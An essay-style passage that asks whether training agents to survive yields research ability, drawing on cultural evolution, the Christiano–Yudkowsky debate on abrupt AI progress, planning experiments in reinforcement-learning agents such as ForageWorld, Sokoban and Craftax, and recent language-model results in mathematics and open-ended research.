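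Small differences in how well people copy one another can have large effects. Suppose that each generation of a group discovers one new skill, and that each existing skill has a probability *p* of reaching the next generation. In the long run the average number of skills, *N*, settles where one new skill replaces the losses:

$$N = pN + 1, \quad \text{so} \quad N = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

| Chance that a skill reaches the next generation | Average number of skills in the long run |
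|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 98% | 50 |
| 99% | 100 |

The members of all these groups are equally inventive. But if making a telescope depends on fifty earlier skills, such as melting sand and grinding glass, a group that copies with 90% success will practically never have them all at once. Someone comparing an individual from a 90% group with one from a 99% group might hardly notice a difference.

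Johan Lind, who modelled the ravens' planning as associative learning, proposes with Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist that people are much better than other animals at remembering the order in which things happened. This could help people copy skills with many steps. A learner who gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time gets the whole skill right only 35% of the time, while one who gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 90% of the time. In the model above, the first learner could sustain one or two such skills and the second about ten. This fits the finding that two-year-old children do better than apes mainly at learning from others and understanding them.

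Other animals also learn from each other. In experiments published in 2024, bumblebees and chimpanzees learned from others of their species how to do things they had not invented alone. This is evidence against any theory that only humans can copy what they couldn't work out themselves. But if no animal in a group invents a skill, the researchers have to teach it to the first one, so these experiments start with a human discovery. For knowledge to accumulate, later learners must also improve on what they copy and pass on the improvement. Animals that fail to invent something during an experiment might also invent it if they had more time.

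Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than genetic evolution. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a human brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion per generation, compared with one round of natural selection. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster.

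The figure depends on two guesses, that an adjustment to a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection and that a ten-thousandth of learning lasts. Most of what people learn is temporary, such as where the berries are this week, or a skill every child has to relearn, such as walking. If only a billionth lasted, culture would be hardly faster than genes. Culture is plainly faster, since physics has changed enormously in 400 years and human brains have not, but the estimate can't show how much faster.

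Sutton called learning from elders a small thing on top of trial and error, and the model supports him in the sense that going from 90% to 99% may matter little to the animal. But over a few hundred generations, that change makes a large difference to what the group can do, which reward within one life never measures. A person who grew up alone on an island might learn to fish and find shelter, but would almost certainly not discover calculus. So even in humans, success at surviving does not by itself imply the ability to do advanced research. That ability depends on knowledge that others have already gained and a brain that can use it.

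These explanations could all be true. Hunting may have rewarded people for testing hypotheses, the same reasoning may have worked on other subjects, and culture may have supplied subjects that no one person could have reached. The evidence for culture is strongest as an explanation of why physics appeared so recently. Culture explains less well why chimpanzees, which also live in groups and learn from one another, have not built up anything comparable.

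### What selection was not selecting for

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Because the gap between the two species opened so quickly, some people infer that AI systems could also jump from limited usefulness to enormous power. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued against this inference in a 2018 essay, and Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in 2021.

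Christiano argues that chimpanzees are bad at science and technology because evolution never selected them for either. Selection gradually improves whatever affects reproduction, but other abilities can change abruptly as a side effect. Because engineers will select AI systems for usefulness all along, he expects their usefulness to grow more smoothly.

Suppose, for example, that an animal's ability at science equals its skill at thinking multiplied by its skill at passing on knowledge, and that each skill starts at 1 and can rise to 10. If selection first makes nine improvements to thinking alone, ability at science reaches 10 × 1 = 10. If passing on knowledge then becomes useful, nine more improvements take it to 10 × 10 = 100. Most of the gain comes in the second half and looks like a sudden jump. A breeder who wanted scientists would have improved both skills together, reaching 6 × 5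 = 30 after nine improvements, and would have seen a more even rise.

Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are useless because their intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no animal's ancestors had to deal with all of these, so selection could not have trained a brain for each one. But selection still produced humans, and it doesn't add very many genes in a few million years. This suggests to him that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can make it work on far more subjects. He also argued that the differences between evolution and engineering don't show that engineering will be smooth.

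In the example, this would mean that science doesn't work at all until both skills score at least 8. A breeder would see no result from the first thirteen improvements, then a jump to 64 with the fourteenth. Until then, the breeder couldn't use science scores to choose the most promising animals, since all the scores would be zero. Neither man has shown which version is closer to the truth, but both positions are compatible with the small-change reading. They disagree about whether somebody looking for the small change's effect would see it appear gradually.

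Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, examined Christiano's argument by asking why chimpanzees have so little culture. One possibility is that culture helps little until copying becomes accurate, as in the table above. Another is that even a little culture would have benefited chimpanzees, but it was hard to evolve because it requires both a teacher and a learner, and the teacher may get nothing in return. A third is that culture depends on complicated skills, such as an infant's ability to pick up a language, that build on earlier ones.

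Christiano's argument works best if natural selection only had trouble starting culture, since a breeder could then have developed it gradually. Ngo found this plausible but far from certain, because animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite the same difficulty. He also doubted that engineers would always notice simple improvements, because AI researchers long dismissed neural networks.

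Ngo nevertheless came to think that the human case was weaker evidence for a jump in AI. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in late 2021, he said that humans had developed abruptly partly because no other intelligent species was there to teach them, whereas humans can fill in whatever AI systems can't yet do. Yudkowsky answered that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that the history of AI would probably have some too. This is reasonable as a warning, but it gives no way to predict where the thresholds will be or whether research will lie beyond one.

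### Breeding a scientist

Christiano has also suggested that a mind no more capable than a crow's could conceivably be far better than humans at science if it were built for science. A crow's brain controls flight, finds food and keeps track of rivals. He is asking what the same amount of brain could do if all of it had developed for research.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had trouble imagining this even for a mind with a chimpanzee's general intelligence. Ngo replied that he expected AI systems without general intelligence to become better at research than people of low ability. Such people are generally intelligent and have much the same kind of brain as Einstein, so Ngo thought it would be odd if the systems' limits fell in the narrow gap between those people and Einstein. Yudkowsky thought the limits would fall below both. He did not count rearranging what others had written as science,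 and asked for something like inventing a handaxe when nobody had ever seen one. They were discussing GPT-3, which later models have far surpassed, so its failures do not settle the disagreement.

Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguishes agents that do well at many tasks because somebody has optimised them for each one from agents that can do new tasks, with little or no specific training, by generalising from earlier experience. Christiano's crow is the first kind. A squirrel that learned to survive and then did chemistry would be the second kind, and only the second kind would support the inference from survival to research. If the crow succeeded, it would show that research doesn't require a large brain, but not that surviving leads to research.

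Both approaches have difficulties. Training on research requires a way to score it, and scoring can be slow. The forester would need a thousand years to run a thousand trials in a row. Mathematics is easier because one can check a proof quickly. Generalising avoids the need for a score in every subject, but something has to make an agent generalise. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview by Filan, Ngo suggested that an agent in a narrow domain can memorise rules that work there, whereas one that faces many environments, long tasks or little data needs more than memorised rules. This resembles the earlier argument that novel seasons in a forest favour planning over habit, and suggests that what an agent learns by surviving depends on how varied its conditions are.

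Ngo also told Filan that the environment in which humans evolved specialised them for gathering resources, fighting and moving into new areas, not for mathematical research. If so, a brain of the same size could probably be built to do science much better than humans do. The two kinds of ability would also be less closely linked, since an AI system trained differently might become good at research while remaining worse than people at gaining resources and power.

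Pope rejects the use of human evolution in these arguments. He compares it to worrying that all cars might explode because one manufacturer used landmines as hubcaps. He thinks human abilities jumped because each generation had been learning an enormous amount and losing nearly all of it, until culture provided a way to keep some. AI developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than training billions of learners and deleting each one after a slight adjustment to its starting settings.

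He is right that this cause can't produce the same jump where it is absent. He also makes a good point that humans became so general by exploring more subjects and teaching one another what they found, rather than through one small change to the brain. On this view, an agent that has only gathered food should not suddenly become good at chemistry. He still thinks AI could progress very fast by other means, such as AI systems helping to improve AI or seeking out new data for themselves.

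But Pope's account doesn't explain why chimpanzees didn't accumulate culture as human ancestors did. Chimpanzees also lose most of what they learn when they die, and they would also benefit from keeping more of it. Something about human ancestors allowed them to accumulate culture, and part of that was presumably in their brains. Pope could accept a small change that improved copying, as long as it did not supply the general knowledge itself. The small-change reading would then be true of a population with many generations to learn in, and possibly false of a single agent.

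### A success that observers could not have missed

All of these arguments start from the fact that evolution produced a species capable of science. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, ask how much evidence this gives that human-level intelligence was likely to evolve. It might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, anyone who asks the question will find that their own species evolved it, which is called an observation selection effect.

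In terms of probability, if *E* is the observation that one's own species can do science,

$$\frac{P(\text{easy} \mid E)}{P(\text{hard} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{easy})}{P(E \mid \text{hard})}$$

Both probabilities in the last fraction are 1 for anyone able to ask the question, so the observation does not change the odds. Observing that squirrels don't do science can change the odds, because people would be there to observe squirrels whether or not squirrels did science.

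This calculation follows from the *self-sampling assumption*, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of some chosen kind. A rival principle, the *self-indication assumption*, adds that an observer's existence favours theories on which there are more observers like them. Suppose science arises on one in ten planets with life under one theory and on one in a million under another. The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 100,000. For Shulman and Bostrom's two possibilities the factor would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. They note that many people will object to such a strong conclusion from so little, and philosophers have not settled which principle is right.

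Under the self-sampling assumption, species outside the human line provide better evidence, because people would exist whether or not those species had become intelligent. Octopuses can remember things and use tools, although their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and resembled a tiny worm. Elephants and crows also developed considerable intelligence separately. This suggests that selection for survival produces such abilities fairly readily once animals have nervous systems, which supports the tendency reading for memory and tool use. It is weaker evidence about research, because none of these species does any. Shulman and Bostrom add that a crow's brain may work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thinking, and that the shared ancestor may already have had some rare and important feature.

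The timing of human evolution gives another clue. Suppose burglars have an hour to open several locks by guessing, and we hear only about those who succeed. Even a lock that would normally take a million years to open will have taken them a fraction of an hour. Likewise, on planets where intelligence appeared, evolutionary steps that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable should be spread fairly evenly through the planet's history, so two are unlikely to fall close together. If Earth's 4.5 billion years included seven such steps, and the seventh completed human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six fell in the final six million years would be about 0.8%.

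Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one very unlikely step separates humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. This rules out a long series of lucky accidents, but a single one would be enough to make the small-change reading misleading, because a change can involve few genes and still be one that evolution almost never makes. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists such a rare change as one possibility that animal intelligence leaves open. Another is that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily.

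The step to science could have been easy even though only one living species has taken it, because the first species to develop science may usually prevent a second from doing so. Humans have driven many other species to extinction, including, according to Shulman and Bostrom, all the other hominids. Humans also now occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need.

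## What do artificial agents trained to survive learn?

Nobody can rerun human evolution with one thing changed, but an experimenter can fix an artificial agent's reward, train the same network several times, alter its world, and read every number inside the network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues built ForageWorld to study trained agents much as biologists study animals, but with a complete record of what happens inside them.

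### Life in ForageWorld

The world is a 96 by 96 grid. The agent starts in the middle and sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. Cows live in scattered patches, and eating empties a patch, which refills slowly, so the agent has to leave and come back later. Lakes never run dry. Predators appear near food from time to time and chase the agent if they can see it. The agent can sleep only when its energy is below half, and it can't move while asleep. Starvation and extreme thirst reduce its health. When its health reaches zero, the agent dies and starts again in a newly generated world, so a map of the old one is useless.

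The agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next in 512 numbers known as its hidden state. It learned by trial and error over 3 billion steps, or hundreds of thousands of lives. It had no built-in planning procedure or separate world model. In the main version, it also had to report its position relative to where it started, and training corrected its errors. Many animals keep track of their position too, but these corrections are a learning signal in addition to reward, of the kind that Byrnes thought animals need.

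Early in training, the agents mostly waited near the starting point. After about 1.3 billion steps they abruptly began to travel farther, make more tools and balance food against water better. In a new arena, a fully trained agent first loops out from the start and back, each time in a new direction, until it has seen most of the arena. Then it travels fairly directly between patches it knows. Ants and bees search in similar loops. The agents learned to explore this way without being directly rewarded for it, which modestly supports the demand premise. They also needed memory, since agents without a hidden state got stuck walking in small circles and died much sooner.

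To find out how agents chose among patches, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions by five agents. The agents tended to return to patches they had visited recently, where they had seen many cows and met few predators. They also slightly preferred places where they had misjudged their own position. The model's reported fit implies that it gave the agents' actual choices an average probability (geometric mean) of about 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so most of what determined where an agent went next is still unexplained.

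### Did the agents plan?

The evidence for planning comes from the hidden state. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a simple linear formula, a *decoder*, to predict the agent's position at other times from the hidden state alone. It did better than chance for 50 to 100 steps into the future, and about as far into the past. They concluded that the agents planned implicitly. In a later account, they add that planning seems to have helped in ForageWorld but wasn't necessary, whereas memory was.

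A simpler explanation than planning is that the decoder predicts the agent's future position from its present one. An agent near the northern edge of the arena cannot be much farther north a hundred steps later, so a decoder that knows where the agent is now can already beat chance. Training included a position task that encouraged the network to store this information. When the researchers removed that task, the decoder did no better than chance for either past or future positions.

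At longer intervals, partly different units in the network carried information about the past and the future. This counts against the explanation, because a plain record of present position would not obviously produce that difference. Two tests that Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not run could settle the matter. The first would compare a decoder given the hidden state with one given only the agent's position and recent movements. If the decoder given the hidden state better predicted the agent's later position, the hidden state would contain additional information about where the agent was going to go. The second test would change that information and check whether the agent went somewhere else.

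Agents trained without the position task moved in much the same way as the others and did worse only in large arenas. In small arenas, they survived just as well with no decodable information about their future. They might still have planned in a form that a linear decoder can't detect, so this doesn't prove that agents can survive without planning. But it does mean that ForageWorld is only weak evidence that survival requires planning.

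### Plans inside a puzzle solver

The experiment missing for survival agents has been done with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to solve these puzzles on an 8 by 8 board from reward alone, with no built-in world model. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

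The network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues trained small decoders on these numbers to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Each decoder had only 160 adjustable values, too few to solve the puzzle itself, and decoders given the board instead did far worse. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the player had moved.

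The network built these routes from both ends, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, it first planned a short route that a wall or box blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Its plans became more accurate with each round. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had found that this kind of network also solves more puzzles when it has extra time.

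All of this could be true of a network that represented its future moves but chose them in some other way. To rule that out, Bush and colleagues changed the plans. They built puzzles with a short and a long route to the same place, where the network normally took the short one. For each possible prediction *k*, such as "down" or "never", a decoder looks for a particular pattern of numbers, $w_k$. The researchers added that pattern to the network's own numbers *g* at the square with coordinates *x* and *y*:

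$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Researchers added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route, then let the network play. If the network used these patterns to choose its moves, it should solve the puzzle by the long route.

| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
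|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns are a useful comparison because any disturbance might make a network take a longer route. They sometimes produced the long route too, but much less often. The decoded plans also became clearer during training as the network got better at using extra time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists mostly of examples.

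Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, have since worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain units at each square represent "a box here will move right", and others represent the other directions. Fixed connections extend a route one square at a time, so they encode how each move changes a box's position. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which leaves room for another route. Erasing what these route units had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the network's other units. There were fewer of the other units, but erasing an equal number of route units still cut the share by 41.3%. This network therefore uses the information that its choices reveal, which the theorems about world models had left open for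 agents in general.

So reward alone can produce planning, but Sokoban is a favourable case. The player sees the whole board, nothing moves unless the player moves it, and mistakes can be permanent. The network also has a set of numbers for every square, which makes it easy to form a map of future moves. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of another design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan. Even a network that looks ahead may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines chess positions in which a network's learned preferences override its look-ahead.

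### Digging for diamonds

Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft, is closer to a survival task. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and fight, and it can gather materials to make better tools. It receives 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, and gains or loses 0.1 points with each point of health. Human experts average 14.3 points, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) reports the first agent to pass this level on Craftax-Classic, a faster version of the game.

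The agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) reached nearly every achievement in most games and found a diamond, the hardest to get, in 35% of them. But 69% of its games ended when it walked into lava. In nearly all of these cases its food, water or energy had almost run out, although its health was often still full. The agent loses no points for dying in lava, but starving takes away 0.1 for each point of health lost. Recovering the health later doesn't make up for the loss, because training discounts reward by 1% for each step of delay, so 0.1 regained fifty steps later is worth only 0.06 now. Since the agent had few achievements left to earn, it could expect more reward from dying than from staying alive. When 2 points were subtracted for death, the agent stopped walking into lava this way and found diamonds more often.

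What an agent learns depends on the reward, not the theme of the game, so an agent can do well in a survival game without learning to stay alive for long. This matters to anyone using such agents as evidence. In ForageWorld, by contrast, the agent earns reward at every step that it is alive and well, so a healthy agent always loses reward by dying early.

Naderi and colleagues also tested what their agent had learned about the game's rules. An agent can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. They added or removed a diamond and a pickaxe in scenes from the game and recorded how much future reward the network predicted. The network predicted the most reward for the scene with both in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. In 82% of cases, it also predicted that nearby water would be worth most when the agent was thirsty and in poor health.

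They describe this as an implicit world model. The network does know something about the world, but it may only have learned that a diamond together with a pickaxe tends to come before a reward. Lind's simulated ravens learned the value of a bottle cap in a similar way, without predicting what would happen next. A world model would have to predict the next scene, and these tests don't show that the network can.

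The best-known result in Minecraft comes from Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It learned to collect diamonds without watching people play. Unlike the Sokoban network, Dreamer is designed to learn a world model, and it practises on sequences of events that the model predicts. Its success shows that a learned model is useful for reaching a distant goal, but not that reward would have produced such a model in an agent that wasn't designed to learn one.

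### The deeper floors

The full version of Craftax is much harder, with nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies that the agent must descend through while keeping itself fed. At the end of 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) described the game as unsolved and put the best agent at 18% of the maximum reward. Agents with only a million steps of practice do worse, and *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports 7.09%. In February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reported that no trained algorithm was known to have got past the first four floors.

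*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved on ordinary training by choosing what the agent should practise. It started the agent in situations that earlier attempts had reached and adjusted the difficulty. After 2 billion steps, these agents averaged 46.7 points, compared with 41.9 for the same network without this practice, but they still did not reach the deepest floors. In other recent work on Craftax, a language model writes the practice tasks. In both cases, something outside the agent determines which skill it should learn next, whereas a researcher has to decide that for herself.

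Instead of training a network, Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, had language models write and repeatedly revise an ordinary computer program that plays the game. The program reached the last floor in 50.5% of 2,048 new worlds, and a later version beat the final enemy in 28%. It had up to 100,000 steps per game, many more than Zhu and colleagues allowed, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable. The language models could also read the game's code, whereas a trained network has to learn the rules by playing.

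Gallego's results show why long-range planning is hard to learn from reward. When the language models saw only overall results for each game, they got the program to the last floor in 0.29% of worlds. Scoring each floor separately helped, but it could also mislead, because a change that got the program to the next floor more often tended to make it less likely to reach the last one. In Gallego's example, judging by one stage alone would favor the worse of two methods. The first completes the stage 90% of the time but leaves the agent so depleted that it then finishes the game only 20% of the time, for an overall success rate of 18%. The second completes the stage 80% of the time and leaves the agent well supplied, with a 50% chance of finishing, for an overall success rate of 40%.

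The finished program is also a better counterexample than the squirrel because people can read it, whereas they can't be sure what a squirrel would do if research benefited it. At each step, the program goes down an ordered list of 149 rules, consults its maps and predictions, and acts on the first rule that applies. It is good at a hard survival game but can't form a hypothesis about anything its authors left out. Language models revised the program in response to scores, so a defender of the universal reading could fairly object that it didn't learn for itself. But a squirrel's genes are also shaped by an outside process, natural selection.

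### How far ahead, and about what?

| Agent | What researchers found | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ForageWorld network | Information about its own future position, with no test of whether it affects behaviour | 50 to 100 steps |
| Sokoban network | Routes for itself and the boxes, which change its behaviour when altered | From the next move to the end of the puzzle |
| Crafter network | Predictions of how much reward is still to come | No sequence of future events |

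The Sokoban network's long-term units can predict moves more than ten steps away, up to the end of the puzzle. A plan may therefore involve several boxes and dozens of moves, but all on one small board. The ForageWorld agents show some ability to balance food, water, sleep and danger, though nobody has found a plan in them that combines all four.

The designers partly determine how far ahead an agent benefits from planning. In ForageWorld, as in Crafter, a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away for 0.004%. By this measure, an agent that prepared for a drought 1,000 steps in advance would gain almost nothing. The agents eat about once every 95 steps, so planning 50 to 100 steps ahead covers roughly the next meal. To find out whether learning to survive produces longer plans, researchers would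 have to make distant rewards count for more, though this also makes learning harder.

Some foraging doesn't require planning far ahead. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) found that trained agents left food patches at nearly the best time, given how heavily they discounted later rewards. An animal can decide when to leave by comparing how much food it is finding now with how much it usually finds.

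### Agents that learn to experiment

None of these agents does anything like the forester's trial of planting depths, and the way their worlds vary helps to explain why. ForageWorld changes the map in every life but keeps the same rules. For example, cows are always food and lakes are always safe. Over 3 billion steps, the network can learn these rules, so in each new life it only has to discover where things are. It learns to explore very well, but training doesn't reward it for learning how to find out what causes what.

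In 2019, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues trained an agent on small sets of variables whose causal links changed every episode. The agent could set some variables and see how the others responded. Then the experimenters changed one variable, and the agent earned reward by picking another that would have a high value as a result. It learned to make useful interventions, even though it was rewarded only for using the knowledge afterwards. This is closer to an experiment than anything researchers have shown in rats or crows, because the agent acted to get information it would need later.

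DeepMind's AdA (2023) did something similar on a much larger scale. DeepMind trained it on a vast number of tasks in a simulated world, many with hidden rules about what happens when two objects touch. The agent had several attempts at each task, and it learned to try combinations in the early attempts and use what worked in the later ones, without further training. DeepMind described this as testing hypotheses within an episode.

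Both results fit the reward-is-enough hypothesis well, since testing causes helped in nearly every episode. They support the demand premise only for worlds that require such testing. Like the world-model theorems, they also fall short of research, because the designers supplied the variables or objects and the agent only had to find out how they were connected.

In later work on Craftax, Gallego separated his program's general abilities, such as finding its way and keeping fed, from its strategy for reaching the last floor. Language models then wrote a translator that turns new instructions, such as "reach floor 1, return to the surface and collect six coal", into new strategies, using practice instructions with two to four stages. On 48 new instructions with up to eight stages, the translated programs succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 36% for the old strategy with safeguards against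 spending reserved materials.

This is real transfer, and it took little extra work. The language models produced 11.8 million tokens (units of text) to develop the original program, another 0.6 million to separate out the strategy, and only about 13,400 in an average search for a translator. This favours the small-change reading for new goals in the same world. But the language models that supplied the ingenuity already knew how to program, and every new goal still involved gathering materials or moving between the first four floors.

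### Tests borrowed from animal research

To compare artificial agents with animals directly, researchers need to give both the same problems. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated arena for this. Designers can build versions of laboratory tasks in it, and an agent trained on other tasks then has to solve them to get food. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), the organisers of a competition based on the arena initially kept the test tasks secret so that competitors couldn't train for them.

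The tests covered ten kinds of ability. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best entries did significantly worse than a human child on all of them except retrieving food, working with an internal model and judging quantities. This suggests that agents can learn to forage well without gaining broad ability, at least with the learning methods of that time. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) has since used the same environment to compare language models with reinforcement-learning agents and children.

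The competition also set a useful precedent by testing agents on problems they had not practised. But it only tested whether they could get food in new ways, and none of the survival-trained agents described above has had to discover anything outside the kind of world it was trained in. ForageWorld's agents faced new arenas with the same rules, Crafter's faced new maps, and Gallego's programs faced new tasks in the same game. The transfer premise therefore remains untested in survival-trained agents, where it would be easiest to test.

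### An experiment on transfer

Such a test could use the ForageWorld network and the same controls, but replace the cows, lakes and predators with eight switches and a lamp that only one of them works. The agent may run three trials, turning on as many switches as it likes in each, and then has to show which switch works the lamp by standing on it. How often it is right shows how well it experiments.

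| What the agent does | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guesses | 12.5% |
| Tests one switch in each trial | 50% |
| Tests half of the remaining switches in each trial | 100% |

The agent first has to learn how to give an answer. Boeckle and colleagues solved a similar problem by teaching their crows the timetable with one tool and testing them with others. The agent could practise with a visible wire between the lamp and its switch, which would teach it where to stand without teaching it to experiment. In the test, the wire would be gone and the agent would receive no reward until the end of the series, so it couldn't learn the answer from its failures.

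The experiment needs several groups of networks with the same design and the same amount of training:

- One group learns to survive in ForageWorld as it is.
- Another learns to survive in a version where the rules change in every life, for instance which berries are poisonous and which tool breaks which rock.
- A third learns only to walk to marked places, with no hunger or predators.
- A fourth trains directly on problems with hidden switches, to show that a network of this kind can solve them at all.

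If the ordinary survivors did no better than the walkers while the fourth group succeeded, survival training would not have produced a general ability to experiment. If only the survivors from the changing world succeeded, the variety of rules would matter more than survival. Experimenters should calculate the demand beforehand, as in the invented forest, but here they would base it on how much food an agent gains by testing berries.

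A network that fails might need only a little more training, which is what the small-change reading predicts. To measure this, the researchers would train the failed networks on the switches and record

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\text{further training the survivor needs}}{\text{training a new network needs}}$$

Suppose that a new network needs 200 million steps, a survivor needs 40 million, and a walker needs 50 million. The survivor needs 80% fewer steps than the new network, and the walker needs 75% fewer. Nearly all of the survivor's benefit would then come from knowing how to move around, even though the 80% reduction looks like strong support by itself.

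Testing a hundred networks in each group, including those that survive badly, would also show whether better survivors are better experimenters, as the tendency reading predicts. A similar design would work for planning. The agents could learn to store food in a world without droughts and then, while they are not hungry, see signs of a drought that will start a thousand steps later. For a fair test, their training would have to give enough weight to rewards that far away.

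Even if an agent passed the switch test, the designers would have given it the list of possible causes. In a harder version, none of the eight switches controls the lamp. The real cause is visible only through a lens lying in a corner, and the agent's training has never given it a reason to pick up a lens.

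## Can research ability exist without survival ability?

The opposite of the squirrel would be an agent that can do research but can't keep itself alive. Large language models come closest. Developers first train them to predict human-written text, then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. Nothing in this training requires a model to find food, and people supply its electricity and repair its computers. If a language model can do research, then an agent can learn to do research without first learning to survive.

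### How much research do they do?

The clearest successes are in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made of 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. Most came from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked those he thought most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other four settled none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000.

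Two out of 68 may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean is a separate task from finding it. An earlier AI solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The 17 include every solution, with or without AI and at any cost, so they don't give a success rate for a model.

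A proof that no mathematician had found is plainly a discovery by the standard applied to crows and chimpanzees. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the test, Adamczewski and Bloom call AI's solutions to three well-studied Erdős problems a watershed. They still accept that a small change to a known method can solve a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell whether a proof contains a new idea. However, Erdős and others had posed the questions, and a program could check the answers.

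OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurement, it had an "automated research intern" by September, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Somebody had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The November update reports that agents succeeded on their own at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

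Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. It also reports that the people who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that his idea only began to work well after the agent suggested a change.

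### Questions without a checkable answer

No program can mark an answer to the forester's question about rotting acorns. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by giving an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking the papers' authors to mark what it produced. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and further credit for experiments. It did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. Both authors found that its first hypotheses resembled their own early ones, but they gave its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

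One question was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was trained on. The agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours after small tests, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who marked it, called this "proof by example". Small tests of six approaches can't show that every other approach would fail. AI reviewers repeatedly rated the drafts as inadequate, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. A second run on this question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

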